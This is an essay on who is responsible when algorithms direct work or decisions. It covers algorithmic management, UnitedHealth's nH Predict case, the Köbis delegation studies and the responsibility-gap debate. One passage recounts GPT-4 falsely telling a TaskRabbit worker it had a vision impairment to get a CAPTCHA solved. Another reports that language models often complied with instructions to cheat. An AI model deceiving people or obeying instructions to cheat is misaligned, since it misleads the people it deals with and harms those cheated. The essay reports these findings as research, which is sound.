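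A navigation app usually passes Raz's test for choosing a route, because it has live traffic data that the driver lacks, but not for deciding whether to make the journey. A mistake by the app that would be clear in daylight may not be clear at night. In 2022 Philip Paxson died in North Carolina when he drove at night off a bridge that had partly collapsed nine years earlier. His family alleges in a lawsuit that Google Maps directed him across it and that Google had ignored local people's reports of the error.

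Someone has to decide which picker goes to which shelf, and the warehouse scheduler can coordinate hundreds of pickers better than they could themselves. A picker who wants to do the job she agreed to do therefore has good reason to follow its sequence, but the same reasoning doesn't support a pace that injures her. Her employer's right to give her instructions comes from her contract, not from the scheduler's accuracy. Stephen Darwall makes a similar point against Raz. He argues that expertise alone gives nobody a right to demand obedience, so a person who ignores an excellent financial adviser may be foolish but hasn't wronged him.

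Raz held that a directive can bind only if it is, or is presented as, a person's or body's view of what the recipient should do. A protocol expresses the view of the committee that wrote it, but a delivery route that a program generated a second ago expresses nobody's view, since nobody has seen it. The natural solution is to treat the route as an instruction from the employer who told the driver to follow the app, which means the employer owes her the reasons for it.

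The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff would reject the whole scheme. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argued that nobody can accept another's authority and stay autonomous, because an autonomous person has a duty to decide for herself what to do. Raz's theory allows the reply that choosing whom to follow, and on what, is itself an exercise of judgment, but the follower is then responsible for that choice. The nurse need not justify each dose from first principles, but she must be able to say why she trusted the protocol and whether she read the chart. A worker who can't find out how often a system goes wrong will struggle to explain why she trusted it, and one with twelve minutes a file will struggle to say she read each one, in both cases largely because of the employer.

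### Management by algorithm

Employers have built systems that leave workers little room for judgment. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, reviews the research on these systems. It starts from an older analysis in which employers control workers by directing, evaluating and disciplining them, and identifies two algorithmic mechanisms for each form of control.

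To direct workers, employers restrict what they can see and do, as when a ride-hailing app hides the destination until the driver accepts the trip. They also recommend actions, for example with a map of busy districts. To evaluate workers, they record in detail what people do, often as it happens, and combine these records with customers' scores to rate them. To discipline workers, they replace those who fall short, sometimes by closing an account automatically, and reward the others with better shifts, more jobs or higher pay. (The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to make any decision to close an account.) Kellogg and her colleagues found this control more comprehensive, immediate, interactive and opaque than earlier forms. They also found that workers resist it. In 2019 a Washington television station filmed drivers at Reagan airport who all switched off their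 apps for a few minutes so that Uber and Lyft's software would register a shortage and raise fares.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had requested and obtained their own data from the company. In 2023 Uber introduced a system that varies the customer's fare and the driver's pay from trip to trip. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent after the change, and drivers' hourly earnings fell after adjusting for inflation. Uber did not accept the figures. Because the drivers had volunteered, the averages may not hold for all Uber drivers, but those in the study could not have worked out their pay from any published formula.

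Warehouse systems record work in finer detail. The French data protection authority found in December 2023 that scanners at Amazon's French sites flagged any employee who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and recorded pauses of ten minutes or more. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders published an investigation by his committee's majority staff. It found that Amazon's American warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and described an internal Amazon study that linked injuries to the pace of work. Amazon replied that a later internal review had found the study's analysis to be invalid. The injury rates alone can't settle the dispute, because Amazon's warehouses differ from others in more than their software.

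### nH Predict and the 16.6-day stay

Professionals can come under the same kind of control. The health news outlet STAT investigated one case in 2023, in a series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth, a company that manages post-hospital care for private Medicare insurers, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. The program compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients.

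In 2019 the estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days of care. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified, and two days later, on the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Her medical notes showed extreme pain, and she could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care.

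UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, NaviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1 percent in 2023. It measured the difference across all of a manager's patients. Under the 2023 target, if the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101. If one of them needed nine days more than predicted, the other nine would have to stay a total of eight days less than predicted.

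Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including this one. One of her patients, a 78-year-old recovering from knee surgery, could not climb the stairs at his home when his discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. When nurses thought a patient was not safe to leave, a training document suggested that case managers point to the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A NaviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

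The company denies that the program decides coverage. It told STAT that the 1 percent figure was one of several measures, that it did not apply to individual patients, and that medical directors make adverse decisions based on Medicare's criteria. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) may approve care but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who review each patient individually.

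The two accounts are more compatible than they look. The coordinators' only power was to approve more days, and a target for length of stay discourages them from doing so. Even if a physician signs every denial, the target can affect which cases reach him and what recommendation the file contains. It is harder to establish what the physicians did with the files. A supervisor told staff in 2021 that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", but the company says that it trains reviewers to read everything. STAT's evidence on this point comes from a few former employees and their messages. Several of them thought that the program itself was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

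Raz's test helps explain their objection. Medicare pays for a nursing-home stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day, so a coordinator should act on that need. The program estimates how long similar people stayed, and the physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT that some of them left because they couldn't pay. The estimate may help a family plan, but a coordinator who lets it replace her assessment will not conform better to Medicare's rule. The federal agency that runs Medicare took much the same position, telling STAT that insurers may use a predicted length of stay but may not end care on that basis alone.

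The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, they alleged that the program had a 90 percent error rate and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that the 90 percent is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. The error rate among all denials can't be determined from so few appeals, and it could be much lower if patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

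In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law displaced several of the claims but let two contract claims proceed. Those two depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works, whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and disciplined coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The order does not settle whether the program made coverage decisions.

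On 1 September, a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) indicates that the dispute over the amendment concerned a filed-rate defence, which limits damages that would in effect change prices a regulator has approved. The court has not yet certified a class or held a trial.

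### "I followed the system"

Lynch used to tell angry relatives that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. Soldiers have long made a similar plea. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal ruled out superior orders as a defence and allowed them only to reduce a sentence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is slightly more lenient. It excuses someone who followed an order only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

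The three conditions are a good test of the excuse even when the act, such as ending payment for a nursing home, is not a war crime. Few people who follow a computer's output are legally obliged to obey it in the way a soldier is obliged to obey orders. An employee can resign, though she may lose her income, and the threat of dismissal is far short of the threats of death or serious injury that the Statute requires for duress. Her ignorance is often real, since she may not know how a program arrived at its figure. The third condition resembles Raz's clear mistake. Even a case manager who can't tell whether 16.6 days should have been 19 can see that a patient is unable to dress herself.

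An employee who says "the system told me" may point to nobody a court can try, unless her employer accepts the output as its own instruction, whereas a soldier who pleads superior orders points to an officer. Her plea should therefore count for little as an excuse unless it names the person who told her to follow the system, though it can still count in mitigation. Lynch passed on requests for longer stays and lost her job partly over the target, so her position differs from that of a colleague who never asked.

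People under orders may also feel less responsible. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar et al., 2016), volunteers pressed keys that took money from a partner or gave her a painful electric shock, earning five pence each time. They either chose freely or were told by an experimenter which key to press. A tone followed each press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the volunteers estimated the delay. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they act voluntarily than when something else moves their finger. Under orders, the volunteers judged it to be longer than when they chose freely, by some tens of milliseconds on average, and in a second experiment their brains responded less to the outcome.

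The measure is indirect, and some psychologists think it tracks beliefs about cause and effect more than a sense of agency. Even if it does track a sense of agency, volunteers who felt less in control could still have refused.

A machine's advice may not have the same effect. Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had military cadets act as drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. The cadets worked without support, with an aggressive AI adviser and with a cautious one. Their decisions shifted with the advice in the morally difficult scenarios, which may partly reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine with too little scrutiny. They also reported feeling less responsible with either adviser. Yet the indirect, time-based measure showed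 a stronger sense of agency in the difficult scenarios. The two experiments do not conflict, because the cadets received advice rather than orders and the victims were simulated, but the second does not support the idea that working with a machine simply weakens the sense of agency.

### Giving orders through a machine

The person who gives an instruction may also behave differently when a machine carries it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About three-quarters of those who had to write explicit rules for the machine were honest, as were about half of those who chose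 example data to train it. When people only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than 16 percent asked for full honesty.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with large language models. When told to cheat outright in the die task, people complied 42 percent of the time and the models 93 percent. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. Those giving the instructions did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. The difference came from the human agents' refusals, which an organisation loses when it replaces its clerks with software. Newer models may refuse more often, and the stakes in these games were small.

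The interface results bear more directly on responsibility. Someone who moves a slider towards "profit" never has to tell anyone to lie, but the choice is still attributable to her, and she could foresee the result about as well as someone who wrote the rule out. A company that sets its staff a 1 percent target is in a similar position, except that it directs people instead of a machine, and nobody there has to order a denial.

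Software can also pass a vague goal on to a stranger. In a test that OpenAI described in its 2023 report on GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had set up the test and helped the model carry it out. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. He had asked the right question before following the instruction, so the people who ran the test are to blame for what he did.

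## Whether automation can leave no one responsible

The people who ran the TaskRabbit test chose the model's goal and helped it pursue that goal, so it is easy to blame them for the result. Some philosophers think that learning systems will also cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, and they call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the term in 2004 (The Irish Times, 2023).

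### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that, with older machines, the operating manual determined who was responsible for what the machine did. The manual described how the machine would behave, and an operator who ran it as described accepted responsibility for the results. If the machine behaved differently, the manufacturer was at fault. For example, someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

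This arrangement breaks down when a machine changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Nor could the manufacturer have removed every such error in advance, since the lift learns by trying things that may not work. The argument runs as follows:

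1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control some of the things that learning machines do.
3. The machine is not a responsible agent either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

Matthias leaves the third premise unstated. He thinks people will not give up such machines, so they must change their moral practices and laws to deal with the gap.

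In a responsibility gap, no one is to blame for what happened. This differs from a case in which someone is to blame but can't be identified. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a walker who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame, even if the walker never finds out who that was. The chapter also distinguishes gaps from the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible and it is hard to say how much each of them is.

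Some harms for which no one is responsible create no responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories allow them to assign. A storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution creates no such mismatch. Johannes Himmelreich, whose work Da Silva discusses, proposes that a gap exists only if a human who had done what the machine did would have been responsible for it.

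### Killer robots and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He doubts that the programmers are responsible for what the aircraft chose to do, much as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, summarise the problem by saying that the machine is competent enough to relieve the people around it of responsibility, but not competent enough to be responsible itself.

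Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use, that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias treats the responsibility gap as something society has to manage.

In 2016, Danaher described a related problem that he called the retribution gap. People who suffer serious harm often want someone to be punished, and they may still want this when a robot caused the harm and no human deserves punishment. The two gaps are distinct because the desire for punishment does not always match who is to blame. The public may put a fatal design down to bad luck when a company director is to blame, or demand punishment for an accident that was nobody's fault. Danaher worries that people will look for a scapegoat. In a benefits office, this could easily be the reviewer, whose name is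 on the file.

### Knowingly running a risk

Many critics reject Matthias's claim about foresight. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when he crashes, but we blame him because he had control when he decided to drink. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) calls this the tracing-back strategy. The strategy seems to work for automation too. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it kills civilians.

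Matthias anticipates part of this in his footnotes. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but that this differs from being responsible for what one lift did on one day. He also considers the reply that makers can foresee errors statistically. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, he says, this does not rule out error, so it does not help settle who is responsible.

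This last answer is weak because the agency with the lower threshold could expect to wrongly flag about 49,500 honest claimants, though it didn't know which ones. Someone who fires into a crowd doesn't know whom he will hit either, and nobody thinks this excuses him.

A defender of the responsibility gap has a better reply, which is that some risks are worth taking, whereas the drunk driver did wrong when he drank. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the program wrongly reports cancer in a healthy patient, we can trace the error back only to a sensible decision.

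Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that automation can leave no one responsible and see nothing wrong with it. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates this if engineers have kept the risk as low as they feasibly can, both for each person and in total. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. They also fear that engineers who set their own standard would conclude in good faith that they had met it, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence.

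Himmelreich's test narrows the disagreement. A careful pathologist would not deserve blame for raising the same false alarm, so the patient has suffered an accident and there is no gap. There would be a gap only if a system made an error that a person would be at fault for making, such as missing a tumour that any competent doctor would see, even though its makers and users had tested and introduced it with proper care. Such errors are possible because software can fail on cases that people find easy, but they are much rarer than errors that someone could have expected from the test results.

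### Indirect control

Critics of the second premise also point out that a deployer can control a system without controlling each output. An agency may not be able to predict a learning system's next score, but it can test the system, limit its use, switch it off and decide what happens to people with high scores. According to Munch and colleagues, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that in every relevant case, either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless.

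Matthias replies that people often cannot supervise a learning machine. A program that directs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building handles too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, and a navigation computer has information that the driver lacks. He adds that nobody would need a cancer-diagnosis program if a pathologist could check every result.

That may be true of lifts, but it is a poor defence for a benefits office. The agency could hold back each suspension until an investigator has reviewed the case. This would cost money, and Matthias does count supervision as impossible when the obstacle is economic. But an official who decides that checks are too expensive has decided who will bear the errors, and he can be asked to defend that decision. The Dutch case supports this. Officials chose to use the nationality indicator and to reclaim a full year's allowance, and neither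 choice depended on how unpredictable the model was.

The defender's position gets stronger as systems become more independent. Suppose the agency uses an agent that contacts employers, revises its own methods every month and drafts thousands of letters a day. The agency's managers may have little control over it beyond an off switch. They could have prevented any particular harm by switching the agent off, but they would have lost everything useful it did, so it would often be unreasonable to blame them for leaving it on. It would be more reasonable to blame them for giving it permission to suspend payments.

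### Changing the practice of blame

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap and regards moral responsibility as flexible enough to cover new kinds of technology. According to Da Silva, Tigard suggests that other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps in accountability. The cleaner could get an explanation and a corrected file even if nobody deserved her anger.

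One way to adapt would be to hold machines themselves responsible, which would deny the third premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects this for present systems because blame is pointless unless it can affect its target. The ability to feel pain would not be enough, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The chapter leaves open whether future machines could be responsible. It uses a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells with microchips one by one over a month, to question whether we could be sure that the result felt nothing.

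Legal responsibility may not require feelings, since courts fine companies, which have none of their own. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense.

Defenders can grant that practices change and still ask whether the new ones would be fair. People could learn to blame software, but the cleaner would then be angry at something that can't regret what it did, and the software's makers might be glad to have attention drawn away from them. An explanation would help her more. But as Da Silva points out, if responsibility takes several forms, closing a gap in answerability does not necessarily close one in accountability.

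### An old dispute in a new setting

Oimann and Tollon think the whole debate repeats an older one. Before the British philosopher Peter Strawson published *Freedom and Resentment* in 1962, philosophers usually assumed that having certain capacities makes people responsible, and that it is right to *hold* them responsible because they already *are*. Strawson reversed this order. He started from what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, and argued that to be responsible is to be someone toward whom these attitudes are appropriate.

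Matthias's first premise belongs to the older view, since it treats control and knowledge as prior conditions for responsibility. Oimann and Tollon looked at seven authors and found that all those who believe in the responsibility gap take this view. Some who deny the gap also take this view, but think somebody does meet the conditions. Others deny the gap because they share Strawson's view that responsibility depends on our practices.

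The finding helps explain why the two sides talk past each other, but it doesn't show who is right. Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether gaps exist. Followers of Strawson also need some standard for when a reaction is fitting, because small children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. When we ask whether it is fitting to blame a director for an error nobody could have foreseen, the obvious things to consider are control and knowledge, so the gap can reappear.

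### Four gaps instead of one

So far the dispute has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this focus is too narrow and distinguish four responsibility gaps, which can also arise with systems that do not learn.

A culpability gap, the kind Matthias described, arises when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their conduct to each other. For example, a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because the program that produced it is opaque even to its designers.

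A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Secrecy and outsourcing can cause one as easily as complicated mathematics can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who could not or would not give reasons for errors in the welfare systems of some American states.

The fourth, an active responsibility gap, concerns future harm. It exists when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent that harm, or recognise it but lack the skill or will to act on it. A manager may believe that her product makes life easier and that its effects on privacy are someone else's responsibility. A soldier may know the laws of war but have too little training to resist pressure to misuse a new weapon.

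Reducing one of these gaps may not reduce another. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its secret score with one that anybody can read. The cleaner learns that a mismatch in her earnings added 35 points, which reduces the public accountability gap. But she may still find nobody to blame, because understanding an error afterwards does not mean that anyone could have predicted it. Blame does not always require an explanation of how the score worked, either. The director can be culpable if he knew that nobody could explain the old score and still let it stop people's payments.

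Suppose instead that Parliament makes the agency compensate every wrongly suspended claimant, even if no one was at fault. The cleaner gets her money, which may be what she needs most, but she gets no explanation, and the designer has no new reason to think about late wages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that companies which can easily afford compensation may not change their behaviour. In his 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias made a similar point about the rich, "who can afford to ignore every rule".

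Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, which requires, among other things, that at least one person understands the system and accepts a duty to answer for it. Da Silva doubts that the four problems belong under one name, since they have different causes and may need different solutions. He is probably right that only the first two or three involve the kind of mismatch he defines. But the list is useful to an official who believes that buying an explainable system has settled who is responsible.

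### Answering without fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability because she need not have been careless or malicious.

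Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He caused the death, and like every driver he had an obligation to guard against accidents. Kiener concludes that the child's parents may demand an answer from him. The driver should acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care, though his answer can be short. Shoemaker would say that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment of his.

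Kiener supports his view with Gardner's idea that a reason persists when we fail to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but could not, now has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, after the accident, the driver's obligation to avoid hurting people becomes an obligation to do the next best thing. If he told the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, they could rightly resent it. Ordinary compassion does not fully explain this, because passers-by also owe the parents compassion, yet the parents have no right to demand an explanation from them. Kiener claims only that his view explains such cases best, not that he has proved it.

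Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, which can make someone pay or face punishment however careful she was. The lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but he still must give the parents an answer.

If a self-driving lorry crashes, those responsible might include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and the user. Similarly, in the cleaner's case, the designer, the vendor, the director and the reviewer all had some obligation to guard against wrong flags, and all contributed to hers. If contributing to an outcome is enough to count as causing it, at least four parties owe her an answer. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many responsible parties is difficult in practice.

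Whether Kiener's proposal fills the gap depends on what responsibility means. Matthias begins his paper with two meanings: being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, and being a fair target for attitudes such as resentment. Kiener's proposal shows that a person can be responsible in the first sense without foreseeing or controlling the outcome. It does not address the second sense, and he says openly that he is not writing about blameworthiness. Anyone who used the proposal to claim that there is always a person to blame would only be renaming the gap.

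It may also give the cleaner less than she wants. The lorry driver can answer just by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. If four people at the agency and the vendor each tell her this, they may all have met their obligation, but she still won't know why an honest declaration counted against her. To explain that, at least one of them must understand how late wages affect the score.

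### Reasons to welcome a gap

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a responsibility gap is sometimes a benefit, though most of these writers treat it as a loss. In a tragic choice, a person cannot meet one obligation without failing another, so she will have something to regret whatever she does. Letting a machine make the choice can spare her some of that burden.

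Munch and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary decisions. In their central example, a government must choose whether human officials or an AI system will decide who qualifies for payments to people of modest means. Both make the same number and kinds of errors, but the officials will sometimes be responsible for wrongdoing. This is bad for them because it can bring punishment, guilt or the loss of a job. Munch and colleagues follow the philosopher Victor Tadros in arguing that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even without such consequences. Suppose your daughter and another girl have died in a fight that one of them wrongly started, and nobody but you will ever see the evidence. You would still hope that your daughter did not start it.

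The government therefore has one reason to prefer the machine, although Munch and colleagues stress that other reasons may outweigh it. They also answer the objection that officials would lose the chance to do good. Suppose a recruiter can either judge two applications correctly, or judge three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice. If each right decision scores 10 and each wrong one scores minus 10, both options total 20. Most people would still prefer the first, which suggests that avoiding wrongdoing matters more than adding good decisions.

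Suppose a benefits office would wrongly refuse 100 claimants a year whether officials or software made the decisions. If officials decided, 90 of the refusals would be honest mistakes and 10 would come from prejudice or neglect. Automation would keep officials from committing those 10 wrongs, but the office would still refuse 100 people money they are owed. Ten of them would also lose the apology or redress they could have demanded from a particular official. Automation would therefore benefit officials and leave claimants worse off, even though the office exists to serve claimants.

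The assumption of equal accuracy may not hold for long either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. If so, the 100 errors could become 150. It is also uncertain whether a responsibility gap exists here at all. A government that automates its decisions to protect staff from blame has knowingly chosen to do so, and by the same reasoning as in the drunk driver case, its ministers would be responsible. Munch and colleagues assume that gaps exist and leave aside whether anyone can create one deliberately.

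Danaher's argument applies to fewer of the agency's decisions but fits those better. Deciding whether the cleaner qualifies for income support is not a tragic choice, because the statute determines the answer and an official who applies it correctly has nothing to regret. But if an official has one emergency grant left and two families with equally strong claims are about to lose their homes, it would be kind to spare her the choice. A lottery would do this as well as a program, though, and the families could see how it worked.

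### What cannot answer must not decide

According to a popular maxim, a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision", which rules out all such delegation. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, attributes the maxim to a 1979 IBM training manual.

The maxim's conclusion follows only with a further premise, such as that whatever makes a decision must be accountable for it. But when a city allocates school places by lottery, parents who object complain to the city. Nobody thinks the lottery must be accountable, because the people who chose it are. One could save the maxim by defining a decision as a judgment for which the decider can give reasons. But then it would forbid only what computers of 1979 could not do anyway, and would not cover a program that stops payments overnight.

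It is more plausible to make the weaker claim that somebody must be accountable for every important decision. Since computers cannot be accountable, this implies only that a person must answer for what the computer does. It would forbid delegation where no person could answer for the outcome, which is close to Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons. Christian List, whom Munch and colleagues quote, makes a similar proposal that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible.

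An organisation can also obey the maxim merely by putting a person's name on each decision. The reviewer in the cleaner's case made the decision in that formal sense. She can be held accountable, as the maxim requires, but she could only have learned of the payroll fault by making a telephone call, which she had no time to do.

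## Responsibility spread across an organisation

The manager who gave the reviewer forty files a day could have given her thirty. The vendor could have printed its test on late wages, and whoever designed the reviewer's screen could have included February. Any of them could have prevented the wrong suspension by taking ordinary care. Each can also say, more or less truthfully, that their part was small and that someone else should have caught the mistake.

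### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute, in many ways, to what a modern state does, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Each contributor could have known and acted, unlike in a responsibility gap, but each one's share looks too small to blame them for.

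A person's blame for a wrong does not shrink just because others contributed to it. If two men push a neighbour's car off a cliff, each is responsible for the loss of the whole car. Each official's share of the blame looks small partly because people think of blame as a fixed amount to be divided. On that view, forty officials who contributed to a wrong would each bear a fortieth of the blame, and an agency could reduce each official's share by hiring more officials.

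Thompson judges each person's responsibility by asking whether her act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted willingly and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. An official who meets these conditions can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have done the same, although the size of her part may affect how much blame she deserves. Thompson rejects the common response of blaming whoever is at the top, because it lets a minister announce that he takes full responsibility and then carry on as before. He also rejects another common response, blaming the organisation as a whole, because it doesn't tell any official what she should have done differently.

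### Bugs, scapegoats and licences

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers had created four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Programmers reused code from an older model, engineers removed the mechanical safeguards that had hidden the code's faults, and operators got used to error messages that the manual didn't explain.

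The fact that all software has bugs doesn't excuse a manufacturer in this position. Somebody may still have been able to find this bug, and anyone who expects bugs has a reason to keep the mechanical safeguards. It is easy to make the same excuse for machine learning, because even a properly built model may be wrong 5 percent of the time. But the organisation still chose what would happen to people when the model was wrong, as with the threshold for fraud flags.

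People also blame the computer. A clerk who tells a customer that "the computer made a mistake" may be right about the cause, but a computer can't give reasons or make amends. Software companies also commonly claim full property rights in their products while using licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do, a practice known as ownership without liability. The vendor of the cleaner's fraud score kept its weights secret, saying it owned them, and would presumably point to its contract if she complained. Courts are now testing how far vendors can disclaim responsibility, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

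### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, blaming the human operator protects the system and the people who built it.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. From another instrument's reading, they believed there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Public accounts focused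 on operator error. The presidential commission that investigated also thought the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room. Thirteen months before the accident, after a similar incident at another plant, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but it had not done so.

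Institutions can also do the opposite and claim that the system alone was responsible. In 2020, when the pandemic closed British schools, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades, and the model lowered almost 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. After an outcry, the government went back to the teachers' grades, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But the model had kept the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, as the education secretary had instructed the regulator to do.

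Blaming the operator and blaming the algorithm are equally convenient for whoever set the system's goal. In Australia, officials blamed welfare recipients for failing to prove that the computer was wrong.

### Robodebt and the averaging error

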